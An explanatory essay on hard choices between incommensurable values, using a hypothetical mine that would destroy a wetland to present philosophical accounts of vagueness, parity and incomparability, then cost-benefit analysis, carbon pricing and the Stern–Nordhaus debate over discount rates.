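Suppose there is a middle zone in which neither having the mine nor having no mine is better. The zone's upper edge is presumably vague. For some gain, perhaps 5,500 million dollars, it is unclear whether the mine is still inside the zone or already better than no mine. Either way, having no mine is not better than having the mine. The collapsing principle, with the mine as A and no mine as B, then implies that the mine is better, so the case was not unclear after all. The same reasoning removes every other unclear case, which would leave the zone with a sharp edge. Because "better" is obviously vague somewhere,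 Broome concluded that there is no such zone.

Dorr and colleagues accept Broome's conclusion but reject the principle, because of cases like this one. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The bronze without the crown is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the bronze with the crown is heavier than the statue. The statue would therefore have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is absurd. Other philosophers have proposed repairs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the counterexamples weaken Broome's case. Without the principle, a defender of the vagueness explanation can still argue that vagueness exists anyway and explains the official's reactions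 without any new relation between values.

Chang objects that vagueness would make hard choices too easy. If someone is a borderline case of baldness, we can call them bald or not without making a mistake. But two ministers who disagree about the mine seem to have a real disagreement, which would continue even after they had listed every acceptable meaning of "better". Dorr and colleagues reply that it is also vague which careers count as good, and that people disagree about that just as seriously. The stakes could explain the rest of the difference between baldness and the mine, since the ministers' decision could destroy a wetland.

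A ministry that accepted the vagueness view could make the concept more precise, for instance by ruling that a hectare of marsh counts for at least $4.5 million in every licence decision. Building no mine would then be better than building the full mine. But neither the facts about the marsh nor the meanings of words determine whether the figure should be $4.5 million or $3.5 million, so the ministry would be making a value judgement when it chose the definition.

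### Options on a par

Epistemicists and defenders of vagueness usually assume that if two things are comparable, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang notes in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that quantities such as length and weight behave this way, but doubts that values must, because values have qualities as well as amounts. For example, sorbet and pie give different kinds of pleasure, and the difference can be large without making either better.

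| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is the difference greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | Yes, A | Yes |
| A is worse than B | Yes, B | Yes |
| A and B are equally good | No | No |
| A and B are on a par | No | Yes |

According to *Hard Choices*, two options are on a par if they have very different qualities but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall. A teacher might give a B to both an original but poorly developed essay and a solid but derivative one, without thinking that either is better or that they are exactly equal.

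Chang's best-known argument that such options are comparable is the chaining argument. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that begins with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the last, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang claims that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. If so, the next sculptor up the series is also comparable with Mozart, and so on up to Michelangelo.

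Almost everyone would say that a version of the mine that destroys all 1,000 hectares for a total gain of 10 million dollars is worse than no mine. If the gain rises by 10 million dollars at a time, it reaches 4,000 million after 399 steps. If no single step can make the mine incomparable with no mine, then the mine with the 4,000 million dollar gain is comparable with no mine. If the small improvement argument also shows that this mine is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as no mine, only parity is left.

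Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument looks like a sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, until no sand is left. In the mine example, an extra 10 million dollars also seems too little to turn a mine that is worse than no mine into one that isn't. If we applied that reasoning for 399 steps, we would conclude that the full mine is worse than no mine, and with enough further steps, that every mine is, however profitable. Chang anticipated this objection, but Elson argues that her defence misses one way the argument could be a sorites, and that no argument of this type is likely to establish parity.

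Chang has another argument that doesn't depend on small steps. People choose careers, homes and spouses rationally, and Chang thinks they couldn't if the options were incomparable. This argument is more promising, but it fails if people can choose rationally between incomparable options, as Raz thinks they can.

### More than one permissible preference

Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of rational preference rather than differences in value. On his account, one option is better than another if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. Two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either.

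Suppose it is reasonable to value a hectare at any price from $3 million to $5 million. The mine is better than no mine only if its gain exceeds the value of 1,000 hectares at every reasonable price, which means a gain of more than $5,000 million. It is worse only if it gains less than $3,000 million. The old plan gains $4,000 million and the new one $4,010 million, so a reasonable person may prefer either the mine or no mine under both plans. The new plan is still better than the old one, because it ranks higher at every reasonable price. All the premises of the small improvement argument are therefore true, and the official has made no mistake.

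This approach allows for more relations than Chang's four. A person comparing two options can prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent or have no settled attitude. Each of these four attitudes may or may not be rationally permissible, but at least one must be, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations. Rabinowicz presents these as logical possibilities and accepts that other considerations may rule some out.

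Dorr and colleagues object that the account breaks the ordinary logic of "better". Suppose reason permits only values from $3 million to $4 million a hectare, and the mine gains $4,000 million. Everyone must then prefer the mine, except those who choose exactly $4 million, who must be indifferent. By Rabinowicz's definitions, the mine is at least as good as no mine, and no mine is not at least as good as the mine, yet the mine isn't better, because reason doesn't require everyone to prefer it. Rabinowicz seems willing to accept this result. It matters little for the ministry, since in this example it arises only at the edge of the permitted range. A more serious difficulty is that someone has to say why $3 million is a reasonable value and $2.9 million isn't, and if the edge is vague, Broome's questions apply again.

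### Options that nobody can compare

Joseph Raz took reactions like the official's at face value and concluded that such options are incomparable. His explanation doesn't assume an undiscovered price or a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

Boot defends a similar view in *Problems of Incommensurability*, with examples that include policies favouring growth or the environment. Boot argues that a comparison fails in this way when three conditions are met: the values have no common unit, neither value is definitely more important, and each option has a significant advantage. The full mine plausibly meets all three. If it destroyed only one hectare of common marsh, the last condition would not be met, because rejecting the mine would have no significant advantage. Boot concludes that the values have no determinate weights in such cases, and that calling the options roughly equal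 or on a par hides this.

Chang objects that incomparability would put these choices beyond reason. Raz gives the example of someone choosing between a pear and a banana. There are reasons for eating each, neither set defeats the other, and the person takes the pear because they want it. Raz thinks the want makes the choice rational, though he doesn't count it as a reason for thinking the pear better. Chang replies that if the want mattered to the choice, it should have counted in the original comparison, and Raz has counted it twice. If it didn't matter, using it now replaces the original choice with a different one.

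Raz can answer that a choice is justified if there is a good reason for the chosen option and no better alternative. A person can then choose the one they want from two justified options, even though wanting it doesn't make it better. This seems right for choosing between fruits but is less convincing for a minister, because the people who lose the wetland could reasonably ask for more justification than that the minister wanted the mine. Boot is concerned with decisions like the minister's, where impartiality rules out personal preference and the weights needed for an impartial justification don't exist.

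### What the chooser may do

| If the options seem impossible to rank because ... | the official can ... |
|---|---|
| the true ranking is unknown | gather evidence, then act on the best estimate |
| "better" is vague | give the word a more exact meaning |
| they are on a par | commit to one, or drift into one |
| they are incomparable | pick either (Raz), or choose without guidance from reason (Chang) |

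The official doesn't know which row applies. It makes sense to gather evidence first, because a new fact could produce a clear ranking whichever explanation is correct. If no new fact does, the epistemicist's advice has the awkward consequence that the company's small saving would decide the matter after all for an official whose best estimate was exactly $4 million a hectare.

Chang argues that when the reasons the world gives us leave two options on a par, we can create a new reason by committing to something that one of them offers, which means putting our will behind it. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to intellectual excitement and so gain more reason to become a philosopher, while another person in the same position might commit to financial security. People can also drift, for instance into law because it will please their parents. Chang considers drifting rational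 too, but drifters haven't made the reason their own. Commitment can't justify choosing an option that is worse than another available option, so a minister couldn't use it to defend the badly sited mine. Chang's examples are mostly about individuals, and it is harder to say whose will counts when a ministry commits on behalf of a whole country.

Chang accepts tossing a coin between options that are equally good, but calls it "intrinsically irrational" between options on a par. The word "intrinsically" leaves room for outside reasons, such as a deadline. Even so, someone who accepts Sen's standard of maximisation will find this too strict. If the ministry is justified in choosing the mine and justified in choosing no mine, it is hard to see why it may not toss a coin between them. Neurath was willing to do so when reasons ran out. Chang could reply that a toss treats two very different futures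 as interchangeable, but the critics have the stronger argument. Chang allows drifting, and someone who tosses a coin after careful thought seems no less rational than someone who drifts into law to please their parents.

In 2010 Caspar Hare described a stranger problem that arises when chance is involved. Suppose that the full mine and no mine are on a par, that a difference of 10 million dollars would not change this, and that a coin toss will choose between them under one of two schemes.

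| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme X | Full mine, plus 10 million dollars | No mine, plus 10 million dollars |
| Scheme Y | No mine | Full mine |

Scheme X gives the same chances of a mine as scheme Y, plus a guaranteed 10 million dollars, so it looks like the obvious choice, and Hare recommends it. But whether the coin lands heads or tails, the result of X is not better than the result of Y. Anyone who agrees with Hare has to accept that one gamble can be better than another even though its result won't be better however the coin lands.

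### Money pumps

Completeness is the assumption that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. For preferences, it means that a person always prefers one of them or is indifferent. The best-known argument that a rational chooser needs complete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together leave the trader poorer. Here is one for a ministry that cannot rank no mine against either of the company's plans:

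1. The ministry has approved the 4,010 million plan. Campaigners ask it to cancel the mine. No mine isn't worse, so the ministry may agree.
2. The company proposes its old plan, with a gain of 4,000 million. This isn't worse than no mine, so the ministry may agree again.
3. The company offers to restore the saving of 10 million for a fee of 1 million. The ministry gains 9 million by accepting, so it accepts.

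The ministry is back where it began, but 1 million dollars poorer, and the trades can start again. If it had been indifferent between the 4,010 million plan and no mine, it would have preferred no mine to the 4,000 million plan, so it would have refused the second trade.

The simplest reply is that the ministry was permitted, but not required, to make the first two trades. This is true, but a critic can still object to a theory of rational choice that permits every step towards a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers therefore argue that the reasons for an option also count against constant switching. A career goes well only if someone sticks with it, and a mine that one government starts and the next abandons may be worse than either finishing it or leaving the wetland alone.

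Broome has a more general answer. When the ministry traded the 4,010 million plan for no mine, it also chose no mine over any worse version of that plan. The second trade goes against this decision. The ministry may still change its mind, for instance after an election, and it isn't irrational merely because it ends up worse off. It would be in what Broome calls a "puzzling condition" only if it endorsed both decisions at the same time.

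Chang's commitments give less protection against the pump than they seem to. Committing to the wetland gives a ministry a new reason to refuse the old plan, but Chang says that people can undo a commitment in the next moment. She distinguishes commitment from resolute choice, in which someone follows a plan because of what they have already done. Resolute choice stops the pump because a ministry that remembers which plans it has given up, and refuses anything worse than one of them, will turn down the second trade even though it still has no price for the wetland.

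## How cost-benefit analysis puts a price on both sides

Even if no official at a ministry has a price in mind for the wetland, economists can estimate one from what other people would pay to keep it. Cost-benefit analysis converts all of a policy's effects into money in this way. An analyst lists the effects of each option, prices them, discounts the later ones and compares the totals.

US presidents have required or encouraged cost-benefit analysis since the early 1980s. The White House Office of Management and Budget's handbook *Circular A-4* (2023), which the next administration revoked, called it "the primary analytical tool" for regulation. Congress has been warier of it. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Mortality Risk Valuation*, only one federal environmental law explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, and some laws prohibit it.

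### Listing the effects

Analysts compare each option with a baseline, which EPA's *Setting the Foundation* (2024) defines as the best assessment of how the world would develop without the policy. The baseline can differ from the present. If farmers were going to drain 400 of the 1,000 hectares anyway, the full mine would destroy only 600 hectares that would otherwise have survived. In the mine example nobody has such plans, so all 1,000 hectares count as a loss.

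The analyst also has to decide whose gains and losses count. The broadest option is to include everyone affected, wherever and whenever they live. US analysts have often counted only benefits to people inside the country, since most rules have little effect on anyone else. That shortcut doesn't work for CO2, which does the same damage wherever a company emits it. The EPA also says that analysts who count a group's costs must count its benefits.

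Someone then has to trace each effect from the policy to the people it reaches. At the mine, a hydrologist might predict how far the water table will fall and an ecologist how many fish will stop spawning, before an economist prices the lost catch. Some effects are easy to miss. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) points out that ozone and fine particles harm crops and forests as well as hearts and lungs. Double counting is also easy. If people already had the fishing in mind when they priced the wetland, adding the value of the catch counts the fishing twice.

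Some effects are hard to measure. EPA's *Analyzing Benefits* (2024) tells analysts to describe these in words, but warns that an effect without a number has "an effective weight of zero" in the total. It therefore prefers a rough estimate to no estimate.

### Willingness to pay

Steel and diesel have market prices, but most environmental effects do not, so analysts estimate willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. These estimates are based on people's own preferences, not on what the analyst or the minister thinks they should want.

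Revealed preference methods infer willingness to pay from what people do. Stated preference methods rely on what people say in surveys.

| Method | Evidence | What it could price at the wetland |
|---|---|---|
| Travel cost (revealed) | What visitors spend in money and time to get there | Birdwatching and fishing trips |
| Hedonic pricing (revealed) | How house prices change with distance from the site | The view and the quiet, for neighbours |
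| Averting behaviour (revealed) | What people spend to protect themselves | Protection from floods that the marsh used to absorb |
| Survey (stated) | Answers to questions about payment | The marsh's existence, for people who never visit |

The travel cost method relies on visitors living at different distances from a site. Suppose a trip to a marsh costs 30 dollars from a nearby town, where 20 in every 100 people visit each year, and 90 dollars from a distant town, where 5 in 100 do. If the towns are otherwise alike, about 5 of the 20 nearby visitors would still have come at 90 dollars, so the trip is worth at least 60 dollars more to each of them than it cost. With more towns, the analyst can draw a demand curve for the marsh even though it charges no entrance fee.

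Some people value a marsh simply because it exists, and their spending doesn't show how much. The survey is the only common method the EPA lists for estimating this non-use value. A researcher might ask each household whether it would accept a certain extra tax to save the marsh, varying the amount between households. Some economists distrust the answers because respondents don't have to pay. Non-use value may be both the largest part of a remote wetland's price and the part with the weakest evidence.

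Suppose a survey finds that a million households would each pay 20 dollars a year to keep the wetland. That comes to 20 million dollars a year, or 20,000 dollars a hectare. At that price, the 300 hectares under the small mine are worth 6 million dollars a year, but only if every hectare is worth the same. Willingness to pay often isn't proportional to area, and people might pay far more for the last 300 hectares than for the first. Surveys are expensive, so most analysts borrow a value from an earlier study of another place, which adds another source of error.

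### The value of a statistical life

Many environmental rules save lives, and analysts put a dollar value on this benefit based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would pay an average of 10 dollars each to cut their own risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay 1 million dollars to prevent an average of one death. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) use these figures in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* to explain the value of a statistical life, which is the average payment divided by the reduction in each person's risk.

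The EPA recommends valuing a statistical life at 7.4 million dollars, in 2006 prices, whatever the age or income of the people at risk. This is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person, and certainly not what a person would accept in return for dying. Suppose a dust filter cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 200,000 people. It prevents two deaths a year, a benefit of 14.8 million dollars at the EPA's figure, so the filter is worth buying if it costs 10 million a year, but it would not be if a statistical life were valued at 1 million dollars.

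Much of the evidence for the dollar value of a life comes from wages. In the textbook version, lumberjacks demand an extra 1,000 dollars a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, which implies a value of 1 million dollars per life. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, cites the economist Peter Dorman and argues that there is no evidence of workers demanding such a premium. If people take dangerous jobs because they have few alternatives, the pay gap partly reflects their bargaining power and may be a poor measure of how they value safety.

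This is a serious objection, because 21 of the 26 studies behind the EPA's figure used wages. Hubbell and Krupnick are confident in the method, citing five decades of research and an OECD review of 277 studies in 49 countries. Repeating studies doesn't remove an error they share, but economists can also look at what people pay for safer cars and bicycle helmets, or ask them directly what they would pay for safety. Agreement between these methods would be better evidence than many more wage studies.

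### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes a calculation in four parts. Researchers project population, income and emissions, a climate model turns the emissions into temperatures, and damage functions turn the temperatures into losses from effects such as heat deaths, failed crops and floods. They then discount those losses to the year of the emission. To find the damage per tonne, they run the models with and without a small extra pulse of CO2 and compare the discounted losses.

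The official US figures for a tonne emitted in 2020 depend heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which analysts scale down future costs and benefits to present values.

| Source | Prices of | 5% | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013), as revised in 2015 | 2007 | $12 | $42 | $62 | | |
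| Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) | 2020 | $14 | $51 | $76 | | |
| EPA | 2020 | | | $120 | $190 | $340 |

The central figure rose from $42 to $190, partly because of inflation. The $42 is in 2007 prices, and the same estimate in 2020 prices is $51. Lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent raises it to $76. The EPA's newer methods, which include a discount rate that declines over time, raise the 2.5 per cent figure to $120, and starting at 2 per cent instead raises it to $190. Counted this way, the lower starting rates account for $95 of the $139 rise from $51 to $190.

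The figures are probably too low. The EPA left out most of the damage from extreme weather and changes in rainfall, and all of the damage from ocean acidification, which has the same effect as valuing that damage at zero. In 2008 a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule that had left out the value of cutting emissions altogether, because that value, though uncertain, was "certainly not zero". But in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), Clark, the acting head of the White House regulatory office, announced that the US government no longer maintains a uniform figure.

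### Discounting and adding up the mine

To discount a sum at 3 per cent, an analyst divides it by 1.03 once for every year until it arrives. At that rate, a dollar in 20 years is worth about 55 cents today. The EPA (2024) stresses that discounting is separate from adjusting for inflation, and all the mine's figures are in constant prices.

The mine's building costs are due immediately, and all other costs and benefits start a year later. A dollar a year for 20 years is worth (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰)/0.03, or 14.88 dollars today, so the full mine's 300 million a year is worth 4,463 million. A dollar a year forever is worth 1/0.03, or 33.33 dollars. The wetland loss is permanent, so the analyst multiplies its 20 million a year by 33.33 to get 667 million. Without discounting, a permanent loss would add up to an infinite amount, so no mine could pass a cost-benefit test.

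With *p* as the price of a tonne of CO2 in dollars, the sums in millions of dollars are:

| | Full mine | Small mine | No mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net gain over 20 years | 4,463 | 2,678 | 0 |
| Cost to build | −2,000 | −1,200 | 0 |
| Wetland, lost for ever | −667 | −200 | 0 |
| Total before CO2 (rounded) | 1,797 | 1,278 | 0 |
| CO2 | −14.88*p* | −7.44*p* | 0 |

The full mine is therefore worth 1,797 − 14.88*p* and the small mine 1,278 − 7.44*p*. The full mine is the best option if carbon costs less than about $70 a tonne, and the small mine is best between $70 and $172. Above $172, it is best to build neither.

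The official carbon prices fall on both sides of these thresholds.

| Carbon price | Full mine (million dollars) | Small mine (million dollars) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $51 | 1,038 | 899 | Full mine |
| $120 | 11 | 385 | Small mine |
| $190 | −1,030 | −135 | No mine |

At $120, the full mine's benefits still exceed its costs, by 11 million dollars. A ministry that considered only the company's main proposal would approve the full mine, even though the small mine's net benefit is 374 million dollars higher. The ministry therefore needs to compare an option with the alternatives as well as check that its total is positive.

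A published carbon price already includes a discount rate, because much of the damage from a tonne of CO2 comes long after it is emitted. An analyst who uses $190 in the mine calculation discounts the mine's earnings at 3 per cent but the climate damage at a rate that starts at 2 per cent. There may be good reasons to treat distant harms differently, but the analyst should state them. The $51 figure uses 3 per cent but comes from older models, and the EPA offers no 3 per cent figure from its newer ones.

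The price also rises with the year of emission. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $190 for 2020, $210 for 2025 and $270 for 2040, at a starting rate of 2 per cent. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' figure at 3 per cent rises from $62 in 2030 to $85 in 2050. If the mine emitted from 2030 to 2049, those rising prices would be equivalent to a constant price of about $71. That is just over the threshold, so the small mine would narrowly win, even with the same climate models and discount rate.

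### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Some people can lose even when the total is positive. At $120 a tonne, the small mine brings the country $1,478 million after building costs. The people who cared about the wetland lose $200 million, and those harmed by the extra warming lose $893 million. The winners could pay all the losers in full and still keep $385 million, so the mine passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A policy passes this test if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off.

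The test doesn't require the winners to compensate the losers. If they did, the mine would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes some people better off and nobody worse off, and few people would object to it. But many of the people the warming will harm live abroad or haven't been born, so the winners couldn't pay them. As the EPA acknowledges, the test doesn't account for how gains and losses are distributed, so policy-makers need other information to judge that.

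The result can also depend on who starts out with the right to the wetland, because the least a person would accept to give something up (willingness to accept) can be far higher than the most they would pay for it (willingness to pay). Leaving CO2 aside, the full mine gains 2,463 million dollars before counting the wetland. Suppose the wetland's supporters could pay at most 667 million to save it but would want 3,000 million to give it up. If they have a right to the wetland, the mine fails the cost-benefit test because its gain is too small to compensate them. If the company already holds a licence, cancelling the mine also fails, because the supporters can't afford to buy it out.

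Economists expect little gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept as compensation for losing it when the sums are modest relative to their wealth and good substitutes exist. An ordinary marsh with others nearby would meet those conditions, but a unique one might not. The EPA uses "willingness to pay" for both measures, which is convenient but makes the gap easy to overlook.

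The economist Tibor Scitovsky also found that a policy can pass the test and then, once it is in place, a proposal to reverse it can pass too. This requires a policy large enough to change prices across the economy, so a single mine is unlikely to cause it.

### The defence of the method

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis don't have to believe that hypothetical compensation makes a policy fair. The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Eric Posner, for instance, defend the method as a rough but usable guide to people's overall well-being. Part of its appeal is consistency. Suppose a government approves a road that gains 10 million dollars and destroys 100 hectares of marsh, but refuses a port that would gain 200 million and destroy 100 hectares of similar marsh. Approving the port instead of the road would have gained 190 million dollars more and left just as much marsh. That would have been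 better whatever a hectare is worth, so a government that applied one price per hectare everywhere could not have made the original pair of decisions.

A published calculation is also easier to check than a minister's general impression, which may come from a company's private assurance that its mine will be good for the country. Once an analyst has written down the 300 million a year, the 2,000 million and the carbon price, opponents can look for errors in them. Lobbyists and presidents can still try to influence the figures. From 2017 to 2020, under an executive order, the EPA's main estimates included only climate damage inside the United States. But the agency also published global estimates, so anyone could see how much the change mattered.

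Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House regulatory office under Barack Obama, argues that cost-benefit analysis corrects for people's tendency to focus on vivid dangers and neglect dull ones. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles, one of the dull dangers, while continuing to estimate what its rules cost industry. The agency and its supporters said the old figures had given the public a "false sense of precision", according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). Hubbell and Krupnick reply that costs are uncertain too, and that the agency's analysis of a new rule on gas turbines discussed that uncertainty in only six lines.

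They also describe an earlier case, a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production. Counting only industry's savings would have favoured repealing it, but counting the rule's benefits as well showed that repeal would make society worse off. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer, has long urged environmentalists to use cost-benefit analysis rather than leave it to their opponents. He said in WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that the new policy could make further rollbacks easier.

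These cases are good evidence against pricing only one side, but they don't prove that pricing both sides is better than pricing neither. Industry's costs appear on invoices, so somebody will always add them up, but no invoice shows the value of a wetland or a healthy lung. A ministry that refuses to price nature will therefore probably end up comparing a figure for industry's costs with a written description of the environmental harm. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped to introduce the social cost of carbon, went further and told the journalist Lisa Friedman that without it "feelings, not facts" would guide policy. That overstates the case, since the choice of a discount rate isn't purely a matter of fact.

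Defenders also argue that every decision implies a price, even when officials say they would never price a wetland, so officials may as well know what price they are implying. With carbon at $51 a tonne and a 3 per cent discount rate, a ministry that licenses the full mine acts as if a hectare of wetland were worth less than about $26,000 a year. Licensing the small mine implies a value between $26,000 and $110,000, and refusing both implies a higher one.

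The implied price is worth looking at, since it might shock a minister into thinking again. But it follows from the minister's choice, so it can't justify that choice. If the minister tossed a coin between the full mine and no mine, heads would imply a value below 26,000 dollars a hectare and tails a value above 110,000, but neither result would be a reason to believe the value it implied. To defend the full mine by saying that a hectare is worth less than 26,000 dollars, the minister needs grounds for that judgement other than the decision itself.

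Implied prices are more useful for comparing several decisions. If the ministry licensed the full mine this year but refused a project last year because it valued a similar marsh at more than 110,000 dollars a hectare, it has probably made the same mistake as the government with the road and the port. Either protecting the wetland now or allowing the earlier project would have made its decisions consistent, but the two implied prices don't show which would have been better.

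## The value judgements inside the calculation

So far the mine's figures have depended on a 3 per cent discount rate and on the rule that a dollar counts the same whoever gains or loses it. Both assumptions involve value judgements that facts about mines or wetlands cannot settle. Economists have argued about both for decades, and in 2026 the EPA started a similar argument about which effects an analyst should price at all.

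### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how much of its income a nation should save. Economists still choose discount rates with a formula that follows from his answer:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. *δ* (delta) is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later. *η* (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if *η* is 2, it does a quarter as much.

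To derive the formula, call the good that an extra dollar does this year 1 unit. Next year people will be 1 + *g* times as rich, so a dollar will do 1/(1 + *g*)^*η* units of good. An analyst with a positive *δ* then divides by 1 + *δ*, because that good comes a year later. If society gives up a dollar now and gets 1 + *r* dollars back next year, it breaks even when

(1 + *r*) / [(1 + *δ*)(1 + *g*)^*η*] = 1

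So 1 + *r* equals (1 + *δ*)(1 + *g*)^*η*, which is close to 1 + *δ* + *ηg* when the rates are small. At the chosen values of *δ* and *η*, a project that returns less than *r* takes more well-being from people today than it gives to people later.

An analyst who thinks people born a century from now matter just as much as people alive today can therefore set *δ* to zero and still discount a future dollar, because it will probably go to someone richer. If the analyst expected people to become poorer, *g* would be negative and the discount rate could fall below zero.

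### Stern against Nordhaus

Nicholas Stern led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006. William Nordhaus, an American economist who later won a Nobel prize for his climate models, was its best-known critic. Stern and Nordhaus put different numbers into Ramsey's formula.

| | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Value today of 1 billion dollars of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
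| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 million |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 million |

Preventing the damage justifies spending less than 5 million dollars today at Nordhaus's discount rate and up to 249 million at Stern's, about 53 times as much. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions straight away, while Nordhaus favoured a modest start that would tighten over the decades. Discounting explains most of that difference. When Nordhaus put Stern's discounting into his own model in 2007, the best carbon price for 2015 was about ten times higher.

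Changing Stern's figures one at a time gives an idea of how much each one matters.

| Change to Stern's figures | Discount rate | Value today of the same damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | $249 million |
| Nordhaus's growth rate, *g* = 2% | 2.1% | $125 million |
| Nordhaus's *η* of 2 | 2.7% | $70 million |
| Nordhaus's *δ* of 1.5% | 2.8% | $63 million |
| All three | 5.5% | $4.7 million |

Only *g* is a forecast. If Stern and Nordhaus had both assumed growth of 2 per cent, their rates would have been 2.1 and 5.5 per cent. With growth of 1.3 per cent, the rates would have been 1.4 and 4.1 per cent. Either way, at least 2.7 of the 4.1 percentage points between them would have remained, because they also chose different values for *δ* and *η*.

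Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and came from a weak imagination. Stern agreed, and his 0.1 per cent allows only for the chance that humanity dies out before the damage occurs. With a *δ* of 1.5 per cent, the well-being of someone living a century from now counts for 23 per cent as much as ours. One death today also outweighs 1,700 deaths five centuries from now, a trade-off few people would accept if asked about it directly.

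Kenneth Arrow defended a positive *δ* by arguing that people may care more about those close to them, as parents do about their own children. That is reasonable for children and grandchildren, but it is harder to justify a constant 1.5 per cent a year this way, since most of us feel no closer to strangers born in 2150 than to strangers born in 2250.

Arrow also worried that complete impartiality would require too much of the present generation. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, calculated how much people would have to save in a simple economy with no technical progress, where capital earns 4 per cent. Under the Ramsey rule, with Stern's *δ* and *η*, consumption should grow by 4 − 0.1 = 3.9 per cent a year. All growth in this economy comes from savings that earn 4 per cent, so people would have to save 3.9/4 of their income, or 97.5 per cent. With an *η* of 2 they would have to save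 about 49 per cent, and with both of Nordhaus's values about 31 per cent.

Dasgupta accepted Stern's *δ* and concluded that the *η* of 1 was too low. Defenders of Stern reply that, in reality, technical progress makes later generations richer without anybody saving, so the present generation needs to save much less. That is true, and it greatly weakens the objection based on the 97.5 per cent figure. But the exercise does show that someone can't choose *δ* and *η* just because they sound fair, without checking what else they imply.

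### Taking the rate from markets

Nordhaus chose *δ* and *η* together so that the formula would match the return investors actually earned on capital, and he didn't defend his *δ* as an ethical truth. Economists call this the descriptive position. They call Stern's position prescriptive because he started from a view of what we owe to later generations.

The main argument for the descriptive position is that money spent on preventing damage could be invested instead. Suppose a government can spend 100 million dollars today to prevent 1 billion dollars of damage in a century. If it invested the 100 million at 5.5 per cent, its successors would have 21 billion. They could pay for the damage and keep 20 billion, so a government that cared only about them should invest the money.

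The people harmed would have to receive the compensation, though. A fund would have to last a hundred years without politicians spending it on something else, and most governments that decline to cut emissions set up no fund at all. As with the Kaldor-Hicks test, the possibility of compensation does little for the people who suffer the damage if nobody pays them.

It is also unclear which market to look at. Shares have earned far more than government bonds, partly because investors want a higher return for taking risks. Whether the high rate or the low one suits climate policy depends on the futures in which the policy brings the most benefit. If warming does most harm in futures where the economy has boomed, cutting emissions is a risky investment, like buying shares. If it does most harm in futures where the economy has done badly, cutting emissions is more like insurance, which people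 buy even though its average return is negative. Economists can study which is the case, but they haven't settled it.

A deeper objection is that markets show only how people treat their own futures. Someone who borrows at 15 per cent for a holiday is impatient about their own life, but may not think that strangers in 2126 matter less. Those strangers also can't trade in today's markets, which was Neurath's complaint about the price of coal.

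Nordhaus's best reply is that somebody has to choose a discount rate, and that the public, which saves and borrows at market rates, never asked Stern to choose for it. He accused Stern's review of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". The accusation is fair, but an analyst who takes the rate from the market also decides for the public that people's behaviour as investors should determine what they do for their descendants.

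Most specialists now take a position between the two. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The median long-run rate was 2 per cent, and more than nine in ten found some rate between 1 and 3 per cent acceptable. Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent is well above that range. A survey can't show that the experts are right about what we owe the future, but a ministry that used 5.5 per cent for long-term damage would have little expert support.

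### What governments use

US agencies have gone back to the 2003 edition of the White House handbook, under which they report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The 3 per cent comes from the past return on government bonds and the 7 per cent from the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 2023 edition had replaced both with 2 per cent, mainly because bond returns had fallen, so even the descriptive approach had moved much closer to Stern's rate. A billion dollars of damage in 100 years is worth 52 million today at 3 per cent and 1.2 million at 7 per cent.

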